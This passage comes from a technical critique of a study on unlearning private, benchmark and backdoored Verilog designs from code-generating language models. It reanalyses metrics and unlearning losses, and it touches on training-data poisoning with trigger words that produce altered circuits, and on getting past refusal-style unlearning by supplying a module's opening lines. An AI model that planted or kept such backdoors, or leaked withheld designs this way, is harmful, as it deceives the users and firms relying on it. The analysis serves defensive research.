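For the clean model on the private modules, the formula gives $2\times(50-53.28)=-6.56$, which matches the table. It reproduces 12 of the 15 entries to within 0.01, a difference explained by rounding. The three exceptions are all for unlearned models. The table has −24.33 for RTLLM where the formula gives −15.42, and −23.67 for VerilogEval where the formula gives 34.16. For the malicious designs, it has 84.60 where the formula gives 8.46, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

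The formula matches the *MUSE* definition with the retrained model's AUC fixed at 50% and the AUC counted in the opposite direction. This reversed count also fits Lee and colleagues' sign convention, in which positive values mean forgetting too much and negative values mean forgetting too little. So Wang and colleagues probably used a *MUSE*-style calculation without the retrained model's measured score. If so, the column mostly restates Min-K% as a distance from chance.

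Subtracting the clean model's Min-K% from the other models' gives the comparison that the definition in *SALAD* describes:

| Forget set | Printed PrivLeak, sensitive | Printed PrivLeak, unlearned | Min-K% minus clean, sensitive | Min-K% minus clean, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM | −31.92 | −24.33 | +0.73 | −7.52 |
| VerilogEval | −63.87 | −23.67 | +47.17 | −1.85 |
| Public GitHub designs | 3.03 | 5.27 | +15.25 | +14.12 |
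| Private modules | −60.76 | 1.95 | +27.10 | −4.26 |
| Malicious designs | −99.94 | 84.60 | +44.76 | −9.44 |

The printed figures are most misleading for the GitHub designs. The sensitive model trained on all of them, yet its printed figure is 3.03, which would mean almost no leakage. The unlearned model's figure is 5.27, also close to zero. Compared with the clean model, the sensitive model scores 15 points too high, and unlearning removed only about one of those points.

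Two measures give conflicting results for the same unlearned model on the same private modules. On one measure, the model comes within about 4 points of the clean model, which suggests that unlearning succeeded. On Min-K%++, it scores 29.74% against the clean model's 74.56%, which indicates severe over-forgetting. *SALAD* provides no independent evidence for choosing between the two results.

### Public designs were probably in the base model already

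The clean model in *SALAD* is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which may have seen public designs in pre-training. In *VeriContaminated*, Wang and colleagues ran Min-K% and CDD on that base model and eleven others, using the two Verilog benchmarks. In *SALAD*, they ran the same tests with the same thresholds on the clean model. For some of these models, the table shows the share of problems that each test flagged as probable training data.

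| Model | RTLLM, Min-K% | RTLLM, CDD | VerilogEval, Min-K% | VerilogEval, CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 97.44% | 98.72% |
| Llama 2 | 84% | 24% | 67.95% | 17.95% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 10% | 78% | 4.49% | 25.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 22% | 52.56% | 33.33% |
| *SALAD*'s clean model | 100% | 68% | 94.23% | 69.87% |

After fine-tuning on supposedly safe data, the model looks more contaminated on all four measures, possibly because the RTLCoder data contains near copies of the benchmark problems. Wang and colleagues used Dolos to compare each benchmark solution with the closest design in that data and found large overlaps. GPT-3.5 wrote the RTLCoder data, and both tests flag nearly every problem when run on GPT-3.5, so benchmark solutions may have reached the clean model through that data.

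The other possibility is that fine-tuning simply made the model better at Verilog. A model that writes good Verilog is more certain of each token and repeats itself more often, which raises both scores. In *VeriContaminated*, Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of memorisation a fine-tuned model that wrote a shift register with the expression `{shift_reg[2:0], in}`, as in the reference solution. But this is the ordinary way to shift a bit into a four-bit register, which shows how hard it is to tell memorisation from skill. They also attribute the strong VerilogEval results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to contamination, but the models' skill could instead have caused the high contamination readings.

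It is also unclear which text the tests scored. Shi and colleagues compute Min-K% on the text that may have been in the training data, whereas the appendix to *SALAD* describes computing it on sequences that the model generated. When computed on the model's own output, the score mostly measures how confident the model is. Both hardware studies use a threshold of 0.55, which cannot apply to a raw log-likelihood, so they must have converted the score to another scale, but neither describes the conversion.

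Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *NotSoTiny*, a benchmark built from designs that hobbyists, students and engineers had sent for manufacture. They scored the reference solutions without the prompts and compared average scores between benchmarks because they considered thresholds hard to set. Across 11 models, RTLLM's solutions scored consistently higher than NotSoTiny's newer designs. This supports the view that RTLLM has leaked into training data, but the NotSoTiny modules are about three times as complex by the group's count, and simpler code is easier to predict.

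So the test readings alone do not prove that Llama 3.1 was trained on the benchmarks or the GitHub designs. A stronger reason to think so is that all of this material was public, and developers of large models collect public code in bulk. An unlearned model that matches the clean one may still retain these designs from pre-training. The private modules are not entirely free of this problem either, because *SALAD* cites published papers on the projects behind them, so the base model may have been trained on descriptions of the designs without the code.

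### Evidence from ordinary language models

Most research on how reliable these tests are uses general language models. Shi and colleagues evaluated Min-K% on 394 Wikipedia articles about events from 2023 onwards and 394 about older events. Articles from different years may differ in more than whether the model saw them. *Gap-K%* (2026) notes that another benchmark, MIMIR, aims to minimise such differences between seen and unseen texts, and Zhang and colleagues call MIMIR more challenging.

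The type of text also makes a large difference. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives AUCs for both tests on models of five sizes. On Wikipedia, general web pages and medical articles, the AUCs ranged from about 50% to 60%, so the tests often did little better than guessing. On GitHub code, they reached about 77% to 83% for all but the smallest model. These results are encouraging for hardware designs, but Verilog is a small part of GitHub, and the high figures could partly reflect other differences between the code that was in the training data and the code that wasn't.

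Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, fine-tuned 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about invented authors and another 30 without those facts. They then measured how often each test gave a higher score to a model trained on the facts than to one that wasn't. Min-K% did so 93% of the time and Min-K%++ 81%. They also checked whether an apparently successful removal still looked successful after somebody compressed the model or trained it a little more, and both tests did poorly. On the combined score, Min-K%++ came last of 12 measures, with 0.61. The best, at 0.85, was extraction strength, which measures how much of a text the model needs as a prompt before it completes the rest correctly.

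Two later studies followed a similar procedure. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) found that Min-K%++ told models with and without the forgotten data apart 82% of the time, compared with 90% for a much simpler test based on average loss. In *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which used a model that handles images as well as text, Min-K%++ ranked last of 13 measures. Because the three studies used such similar procedures, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would provide, and none of them included circuit designs. Still, Wang and colleagues chose Min-K%++ as the main membership test for *SALAD* because they considered it more robust, and these results suggest otherwise.

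The choice of texts can also change the result. According to *EvoMU* (2026), Min-K% may vary widely between random samples. *SALAD* reports a single figure for each model and forget set, without error ranges, so some of the smaller gaps in its table could be noise.

A positive test result is weaker evidence that a firm trained on a particular design when few of the candidate designs were in the training data. Evaluations usually assume that half of the candidates were, but the real share is typically far smaller, according to Jebreel and colleagues (2026), who studied machine learning models in general. Suppose a test flags 80% of the designs a model trained on and 20% of those it did not. If half of the candidates were training data, a flag is right 80% of the time, but if only one in a hundred was, it is right about 4% of the time.

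A firm checking its own unlearning knows which designs it used, but it still needs a fair comparison group. Dorna and colleagues consider it impractical to require both this group and a model that never saw the forgotten data while developers are still tuning an unlearning method. But a chip company could easily prepare the comparison group by keeping a random sample of its private modules out of fine-tuning. Modules from one project often share code, so if the company holds back single modules, the model will have seen parts of them in other modules, which lowers the AUC. If it holds back whole projects, the comparison group may differ in style from the designs it is supposed to match.

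## How unlearning methods change the model

Wang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Verilog models, all of which other researchers had developed for ordinary text. Each method takes the sensitive model and trains it further, usually for a few passes over the forget set, with a loss meant to make the private designs less likely. Most of them fit a single form, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as:

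$$\min_\theta\ \mathop{\mathbb E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\bigl[\ell_f(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda\mathop{\mathbb E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\bigl[\ell_r(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average over a data set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss on designs the model should keep, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

### Gradient ascent

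Gradient ascent (GA) runs fine-tuning backwards. The program computes the ordinary loss on a private module and moves every weight in the direction that raises it. This amounts to minimising

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}=\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

and it needs no data except the forget set.

To predict a token, such as the `+` in a private counter design, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, a gradient ascent (GA) step pushes its score down in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other token's score up in proportion to that token's own probability.

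| Probability of the private token | Push on its score | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.8 |

GA barely lowers the probability of tokens the model has memorised well, and it pushes hardest on tokens that already have almost no probability. In ordinary training, by contrast, the steps shrink as the training succeeds. This is one reason GA doesn't retrace the original fine-tuning in reverse. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, it takes the model along a new path and leaves most of its internal representations intact.

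The loss that gradient ascent (GA) minimizes has no lower bound. A probability can always get closer to zero, so GA can keep improving its objective by lowering the probability of text the model has already stopped producing. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other circuit designs.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse. They observed it on the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and a clean model respond alike to the forgotten questions. A value near zero means the two are easy to tell apart, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as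 meaningful forgetting.

When GA had to remove 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply, because the model moved past the clean model and kept moving away from it. Its general ability collapsed and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping at the right step would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that step came. They also proved, for a simple two-class model, that GA moves the weights away from their starting values by a distance proportional to the number of steps.

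Gradient ascent (GA) removes a lot of the targeted data. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that it had a stronger effect on that data than a gentler method did. Later researchers have tried to keep that strength while doing less damage, for instance by weighting each part of the update. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes one such variant, which reduces the damage but still gives little control over how far the forgetting spreads or what the model says instead.

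### Gradient difference

Gradient difference (GD) adds a counterweight. While the program raises the loss on a private module, it lowers the loss on a module from the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-L(D_f)+L(D_r)$$

It therefore needs both the private and the public data sets. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues sampled one example to retain for each example to forget. With 703 private modules and about 27,000 public ones, one pass through the private modules would retrain the model on at most 2.6% of the public ones.

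The forget term can fall without limit, while the retain term can't go below zero, so training can badly damage the model for a negligible gain in forgetting. Suppose the typical private token already has a probability of only 1%, and more training takes it to 0.01%. This lowers the objective by 4.6, though the design was already effectively forgotten. The same 4.6 would offset a rise in the retain loss from 0.4 to 5.0, which means the probability of the typical token in a public design drops from 67% to 0.7% and the model can no longer write Verilog.

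Maini and colleagues found that the model produced gibberish after two passes, even when the method used retain data. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) likewise attributes the model's loss of general ability under GD to the method's gradient ascent term.

The two gradients can also differ greatly in size, and the larger one then determines the direction of the step. A later variant divides each gradient by its length before subtracting. The survey on cyber defence reports that, on the invented authors, this variant gave 40% higher general ability than standard GD, with comparable forgetting.

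### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation (PO) never pushes the private design down directly. It pairs each forget-set prompt with a new answer, such as "I do not know the answer", and trains the model on that pair in the ordinary way:

$$L_{\text{PO}}=L(D_r)+L(D_f^{\text{idk}})$$

Here $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ pairs the forget-set prompts with replacement answers, of which Maini and colleagues wrote 100 versions. PO needs the private prompts, the retain set and the replacements, but not the private code. Neither term can fall below zero, so the loss cannot decrease without limit.

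Training a model to refuse makes the design less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. If the first word of a refusal now takes 99% of the probability, `module` and all other first words share the remaining 1%. But once an answer has started with the module's opening lines, no term in the loss lowers the probability of the next line. A user who pastes in those opening lines and asks for the rest may therefore get around the refusal, although training could still disturb the later lines as a side effect. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* makes the general point that learning a new response template does not eliminate the original knowledge.

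Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions. A Verilog model with the same fault would refuse to write ordinary counters because they resemble private ones.

### Negative preference optimisation

The name of PO comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Maini and colleagues tried DPO itself for unlearning but found it unstable. Zhang and colleagues got further by keeping only the rejected half, with the private design as the rejected answer. This is negative preference optimisation (NPO):

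$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\bigl(1+r^\beta\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a second, frozen model, which in the original method is the model before unlearning. The setting $\beta$ is positive. As the design becomes unlikely, $r$ and the loss both go to zero, so NPO's loss is bounded below, unlike GA's.

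Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{NPO}}=W\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad W=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $r=1$ and $W=1$, and NPO takes the same step as GA. With $\beta=1$, when the design's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, $W=0.2/1.1\approx0.18$.

| $r$ | GA | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
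|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

NPO turns into GA as $\beta$ approaches zero. For any fixed $\beta$, in the same two-class model as before, the distance between the weights NPO produces and the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

NPO needs the forget set and its probabilities under the reference model. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) notes that these probabilities can be computed once in advance, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. Most users add a retain loss, which also helped with forgetting in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Forget quality improved when they raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, but dropped at 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the shape of a good answer while NPO removes the facts in it,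 which is close to how a clean model behaves.

The weight depends on the probability of the whole design, which matters for circuits because they can be long. If the tokens of a 200-token module average a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the module word for word in 13% of attempts. To cut that rate to a tenth, the average only has to fall from 0.99 to about 0.98. At that point the weight in NPO with $\beta=1$ has fallen by about four fifths, and a customer could still get an exact copy about once in 75 attempts. One large training step can move the model well past this point, but the loss provides little gradient for further unlearning. A smaller $\beta$ keeps the gradient larger for longer, but makes NPO behave more like GA.

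Fan and colleagues identified two other weaknesses. First, every weight is about 1 in the early steps, so NPO starts as plain GA and can do the same damage then. Second, because $p_{\text{ref}}$ is in the denominator, a design that the reference model knew very well gets a smaller weight than one it barely knew, at the same current probability. In their tests on the invented authors, NPO also did worse on short answers than on long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 against 0.81.

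The survey on cyber defence describes another failure, called the squeezing effect. When unlearning lowers the probability of one text, much of that probability shifts to close paraphrases. In Verilog, such a paraphrase can be a working copy of the design with its signals renamed.

### Which model serves as the reference

For every method that needs a reference model, Wang and colleagues used "the original LLaMA 3.1-8B", the base model before any Verilog fine-tuning. This differs from Zhang and colleagues' choice and changes what NPO does.

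The base model had not been fine-tuned on the private modules, so it gives them much lower probabilities than the sensitive model does. *SALAD* has no average token probability for the base model on these modules, but suppose it was 45%, against 68% for the sensitive model and 51% for the clean one. Small differences per token multiply over a long module, and at 200 tokens $r$ starts at roughly $10^{36}$. The weight is then almost exactly 2, and it stays there until the model's average has come down nearly to 45%:

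| Average token probability under the model being edited | NPO weight, base model at 0.45, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.68 (sensitive) | 2.00 |
| 0.51 (clean) | 2.00 |
| 0.46 | 1.98 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 | 0.02 |

With the base model as the reference, NPO acts like gradient ascent at double strength until the edited model's probability for a design falls close to the base model's, and then its updates shrink quickly. This can remove more of a private design than using the sensitive model as the reference, where the updates start to shrink just below full memorisation. But the base model has also missed the public Verilog training, which would probably have made it better at predicting any module, so the updates shrink only after the edited model has fallen below the clean model. In *SALAD*, NPO did end up well below the clean model after three passes, which is consistent with this, although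 update steps that were too large could also have caused it.

For public designs, the same reference could stop NPO too soon. If a GitHub module was in Llama's pre-training data, Llama already assigns it a high probability, and NPO's updates would weaken before removing what the model memorized in pre-training.

NPO's updates would weaken at the right point if its reference model had never been trained on the private designs. *SIEVE* (2026), which deals with models that handle images, describes NPO with such a reference, trained only on the retain set. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls this model the natural reference for its own method but treats it as unavailable, since unlearning is supposed to avoid training it. A chip company that already had such a model could use it directly and would not need unlearning.

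### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues removed the reference model altogether. Their method, SimNPO, replaces the ratio $r$ with the design's own probability, corrected for its length $|y|$. With their default settings the loss and its gradient are:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\bigl(1+q^\beta\bigr),\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}\cdot\frac1{|y|}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad q=p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

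The quantity $q$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Dividing by $|y|$ keeps a long design from outweighing a short one simply because it has more tokens. This could be a drawback for a chip company whose longest designs are also its most valuable.

The table follows a 200-token module that starts at an average of 0.99. It uses $\beta=1$, with the sensitive model as NPO's reference, and leaves out SimNPO's $1/|y|$ factor.

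| Average token probability | NPO weight | SimNPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.97 |
| 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

SimNPO keeps lowering the module's probability after NPO stops, so the module does become improbable. But a clean model, which never saw the private modules in *SALAD*, gives them an average probability of 0.51, and SimNPO still pushes at about two thirds of its full strength there. Nothing in the loss marks the point at which the edited model resembles a clean one. Raising $\beta$ to 4 would cut the strength at 0.51 to 13%, so the right setting depends on how predictable the designs are to a clean model.

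On the invented authors, SimNPO came out ahead. Fan and colleagues give these figures for removing 5% of them from a Llama 2 model, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Forget quality | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| GA | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| GD | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| PO ("I don't know") | 0.000000002 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |
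| Clean model | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The same study's results look much worse on news articles than on short invented biographies, which are an easy case. A model that had never trained on the articles to be forgotten reproduced 20.75% of their text, while the SimNPO model reproduced only 2.34%, so it forgot too much. It also lost knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep, scoring 39.65 against 53.79 for the model that had never trained on the articles to be forgotten. NPO did slightly worse on this measure, at 37.58.

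*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) explains how this can happen. SimNPO's loss has a floor, but without a reference model nothing limits how far the model drifts from where it started. The study found a sharp loss of general ability even with a retain loss. There is still a reasonable case for dropping the reference when it is the sensitive model. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason step by step, avoids a reference because it may still contain the association that training is meant to remove.

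### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU picks one layer and scrambles what it produces for forget-set text. With $h(x)$ for the activations at that layer and $h_0(x)$ for those of a frozen copy, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as:

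$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\bigl\|h(x_f)-c\,u\bigr\|^2+\alpha\bigl\|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the target lies, and $\alpha$ weights the second term, which keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their original values.

Suppose a layer has only two activations per token, a private token's activations are $(3,1)$, and the target $c\,u$ is $(3.6,4.8)$. The loss is $0.6^2+3.8^2=14.8$, and each update moves the activations towards the target. The gradient with respect to the activations is proportional to the remaining distance, so it shrinks to zero as they reach the target, unlike the gradient in GA. The later layers then receive nearly the same numbers for every private token, which gives them little information to tell those tokens apart. RMU needs both data sets and a frozen model, but it doesn't need prompts paired with answers.

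The random direction has to stay the same throughout. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this on a close variant, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. With one fixed direction, the score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, where guessing scores 25%. When the direction changed at every step, the updates cancelled out and the model didn't unlearn.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge that could help people misuse a model. A developer may not mind if a model becomes useless on a dangerous subject, but a chip company wants the model to forget one multiplier and still write others. Private and public modules share much of their text, such as the line that opens a clocked block. RMU's first term pulls the activations for that line towards the random target when it appears in a private module, while the second term keeps them near their original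 values when it appears in a public one. The outcome therefore depends on how differently the layer represents the line in the two contexts.

According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), RMU collapses all the forget-set activations to a single point, which is more than forgetting requires. Two later variants of RMU adjust the target. Adaptive RMU, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, scales $c$ to the size of the original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) shifts mainly the features that matter most for the forget set.

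The choice of reference model also matters for RMU. If Wang and colleagues used the base Llama as the frozen copy here too, the second term would have pulled the activations for public Verilog towards those of a model without the RTLCoder training, working against the skill the term is meant to protect.

### What the objectives leave out

All six losses score the model on chosen text. GA, GD, NPO and SimNPO use the probability of a particular design after a particular prompt, PO uses the probability of a replacement answer to that prompt, and RMU uses the activations at one layer while the model reads the forget set. The losses don't cover requests in which a customer describes the same module in other words, or supplies half the file and asks for the rest. They also don't cover the renamed copy of a design.

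The losses also don't measure whether the weights still encode the design. Training could lower the loss by breaking up the long run of high probabilities that makes up a memorised module, or by leaving the run intact and adding a small change that spoils the output whenever the private prompt appears. Both give the same loss, but the second takes a much smaller change to the weights. The survey on cyber defence cites experiments on general models in which between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, which looks much more like a small added change than the breaking up of a memorised run.

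*Forget What Comes Next* proposes a looser target than RMU's. Activations for forget-set text may still differ from one another, as long as they carry no statistical information about the next token. This target is more directly tied to whether the model can still predict the design, but the method applies it only to text in the forget set.

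## What six methods removed from Verilog models, and what it cost

In *SALAD*, Wang and colleagues ran all six methods on Verilog models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B five times, each time on the public RTLCoder data plus one of five forget sets: private modules, designs with a planted payload, public GitHub designs, and the benchmarks VerilogEval and RTLLM. Each fine-tuning made three passes over the data at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They then applied every method to each of the five fine-tuned models for up to three more passes and measured the result after each pass, giving 90 unlearned models.

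For each method, they report Forget ROUGE (FR), the share of the forgotten text that reappears, and the membership score Min-K%++. They don't give separate settings for the unlearning step, such as a learning rate or the weight on the retain set. This omission matters because the damage from gradient ascent depends on the number and size of its steps. They generated answers at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p at 0.75, so the model chose each token only from the most likely ones that together hold 75% of the probability. Their test therefore misses any leak that needs a token outside that set.

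### Private modules

Before unlearning, the sensitive model had an FR of 45.1% on the private modules and a Min-K%++ of 89.1%. Wang and colleagues looked for the method that reduced both numbers most, which was gradient difference (GD), at 0.5% and 0.4%. They called RMU balanced and reliable, and criticised three of the other methods. Gradient ascent (GA) also reduced FR to 0.5% after one pass, but its Min-K%++ fell from 96.7% to 53.1% and then rose to 59.0%. Preference optimisation (PO) kept FR below 2% but left Min-K%++ at 76.8%, which they took as a sign of remaining exposure. SimNPO reached an FR of 0.8%, but its Min-K%++ rose from 2.5% to 36.4%, and they warned that the forgotten IP might be coming back.

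The clean model, which never trained on these modules, scores 37.85% on FR and 74.56% on Min-K%++. The table shows how far each model is from those scores. It uses the third-pass figure where the paper gives one, and otherwise the end of the range the paper reports.

| Model | FR | Points from clean | Min-K%++ | Points from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45.1% | +7 | 89.1% | +15 |
| GA | 1.7% | −36 | 59.0% | −16 |
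| GD | 0.5% | −37 | 0.4% | −74 |
| PO | 1.8% | −36 | 76.8% | +2 |
| NPO, one pass | 36.2% | −2 | 29.7% | −45 |
| NPO, three passes | 15.0% | −23 | 11.8% | −63 |
| RMU | 7.0% | −31 | 2.3% | −72 |
| SimNPO | 0.8% | −37 | 36.4% | −38 |

The strongest erasures are all cases of over-forgetting. In a module of 200 words, an FR of 0.5% is a single word. Any attempt at a Verilog module would share at least `module`, `input` and `endmodule` with the original, so the GD model has almost certainly stopped answering these prompts with Verilog. The paper's introduction illustrates successful removal with a model that repeats the module's input and output ports, whereas a clean model would have tried to write the circuit.

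The criticisms of PO and SimNPO based on Min-K%++ look misplaced when their scores are compared with the clean model's 74.56%. PO's 76.8% is the closest of all, and SimNPO's rise to 36.4% moves it towards the clean model. These scores don't make either a good method here, because both have an FR near zero and Min-K%++ has done poorly in comparisons of membership tests on ordinary text. But a high membership score on these modules is not by itself evidence of leftover IP.

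Wang and colleagues give two conflicting recommendations for private IP. In the section on in-house designs, they call GD the best choice for consistent, maximal protection because it has the lowest scores. In their final comparison, they pick NPO after one pass because it has the shortest distance to the clean model, calculated over several measures with extra weight on FR. They note in the same comparison that GA and GD end up far from the clean model and harm Verilog generation.

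Distance to the clean model is the better criterion, but the result depends heavily on the weights, which *SALAD* doesn't state. Besides FR and Min-K%++, *SALAD* reports Min-K% and the average probability per token. With equal weights on these four measures, the unlearned model is 45 points from the clean one and the sensitive model is 36, so by this measure NPO did worse than no unlearning. Adding the PrivLeak column, which mostly restates Min-K%, reverses the order, with the unlearned model at 46 points and the sensitive one at 65.

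There is a reasonable case for NPO, but only after one pass, when three of the four measures are within about 4 points of the clean model and the one that isn't is the least trustworthy. By the third pass, FR had dropped to 15.0%. Wang and colleagues knew that one pass was the right place to stop because they had a clean model to compare with. A firm without one would see FR fall from 45% to 36% to 15% and have no way to tell which figure to aim for. If it followed the paper's advice that two to three passes suffice for in-house IP, it would stop too late.

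### Planted payloads

On the 835 malicious designs, the sensitive model scored 94.3% on FR and 99.2% on Min-K%++. GA and GD cut FR to 2.8% after one pass. RMU ended with an FR of 8.5% and a Min-K%++ of 2.6%. NPO only cut FR to 42.8%, and its Min-K%++ rose again to 47.3%. SimNPO left FR at 67.5% after three passes. Wang and colleagues called NPO and SimNPO less suitable because they forgot too little.

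The clean model's FR on these designs is 74.33%, so SimNPO's 67.5% was already too low. After one pass, SimNPO's FR was 72.48%, and that model is the one recommended in the final comparison, even though the section on malicious code advises against SimNPO.

A clean model that never saw the malicious designs can generate three quarters of their text, presumably because most of that text is an ordinary circuit with a small alteration. FR is bad at detecting that alteration. In one of the paper's examples, a request for an adder returns a subtractor, and changing that single operator has little or no effect on the score.

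The paper's main text does not report how often a request containing the trigger word still produces the bad circuit, which is the figure a firm needs. The best indirect evidence is SimNPO's Min-K%++ score, which fell from 99.19% to 26.66% after one pass, compared with 38.42% for the clean model. The poisoned designs are no longer unusually familiar to the model, which is encouraging, but a backdoor needs only a few tokens to work, and an average over the least likely fifth of each design could miss them.

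### Withdrawn public designs

The 1,134 GitHub designs come from the test set of *RTL-Repo* (Allam, 2024), a collection of more than 4,000 Verilog samples from public repositories, each with the rest of its repository as context. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, found that 78% of RTL-Repo's entries contain five lines of code or fewer, which reduces the task to predicting the next line. If the test set has the same mix, about 880 of the 1,134 designs are only fragments. That makes this experiment weak evidence about withdrawing a whole encryption module, the example Wang and colleagues give.

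Their account of the results also contradicts itself:

| Method and measure | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| GA, FR | falls from 39.7% to 0.0% after one pass | no forgetting, original leakage rate unchanged |
| RMU, Min-K%++ | 22.2% | 0.7% after three passes |
| SimNPO, Min-K%++ | stable around 36.8% | 10.2% after three passes |

The figures 22.2% and 36.8% match the paper's RTLLM results for RMU and SimNPO, so they were probably copied from there by mistake. The drop to 0.0% appears once under GA and once under GD, which suggests that somebody mixed up the two names. PO seems to have made matters slightly worse, though the paper calls its change from 81.8% to 84.2% an improvement. The 81.8% matches the sensitive model's Min-K%++ score, and a higher score on that measure is a stronger sign of training.

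The final comparison is more consistent and picks RMU after one pass. Its FR is 35.85%, close to the clean model's 37.01%. But the sensitive model's FR was only 39.69%, so there was hardly any gap to close. On the other measures, the sensitive model was clearly different from the clean one, and RMU left it that way:

| Measure | Clean | Sensitive | RMU, one pass | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
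| Average token probability | 38.84% | 48.15% | 47.54% | 7% |
| Min-K% | 33.24% | 48.49% | 47.36% | 7% |
| Min-K%++ | 60.58% | 81.78% | 80.39% | 7% |

RMU ranked first here with a model that had hardly unlearned anything. A distance that gives extra weight to FR favors such models whenever the sensitive and clean models have nearly the same FR, as they do when targets are only a few lines long.

### Leaked benchmark answers

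Unlearning leaked benchmark solutions is meant to make the benchmark a fair test again. GA, GD and PO reduced FR on the RTLLM solutions from 65.1% to between 1.0% and 1.9%, far below the clean model's 58.52%. SimNPO came very close to the clean model, with an FR of 60.34% after three passes. *SALAD* gives RMU's FR after three passes as 44.4% in one paragraph and 14.4% in another, probably because of a one-digit typo. Either figure is well below the clean model's.

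On VerilogEval, the two headline measures moved apart as SimNPO continued:

| Model | FR | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| SimNPO, one pass | 81.3% | 57.5% |
| SimNPO, two passes | 74.2% | 41.8% |
| SimNPO, three passes | 76.5% | 30.8% |
| Clean | 70.2% | 53.7% |

After three passes, the model still reproduced more of the solutions than a clean model would, but its membership score had fallen from 85.1% to 30.8%, 23 points below the clean model's. Wang and colleagues cite this drop in their conclusion as proof of effective forgetting, although the score was closest to the clean model's after a single pass.

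The most direct check of forgetting would be to test each unlearned model on the benchmark it was meant to forget and see whether its score fell to the clean model's. The paper instead reports each model's score on the other benchmark, which measures how much Verilog skill unlearning destroyed.

### How the benchmarks measure skill

Liu, Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia built *VerilogEval* (2023) from 156 exercises on HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. They rewrote the exercises as plain text, since many relied on circuit diagrams or waveforms. In one exercise, the model is given the header of a module with an 8-bit input and an 8-bit output, and the task is to write a circuit that outputs the input's bits in reverse order. A program simulates the model's circuit and a reference solution, feeding both the same hand-picked and random inputs for a few hundred to several thousand clock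 cycles. The answer passes if the outputs agree throughout.

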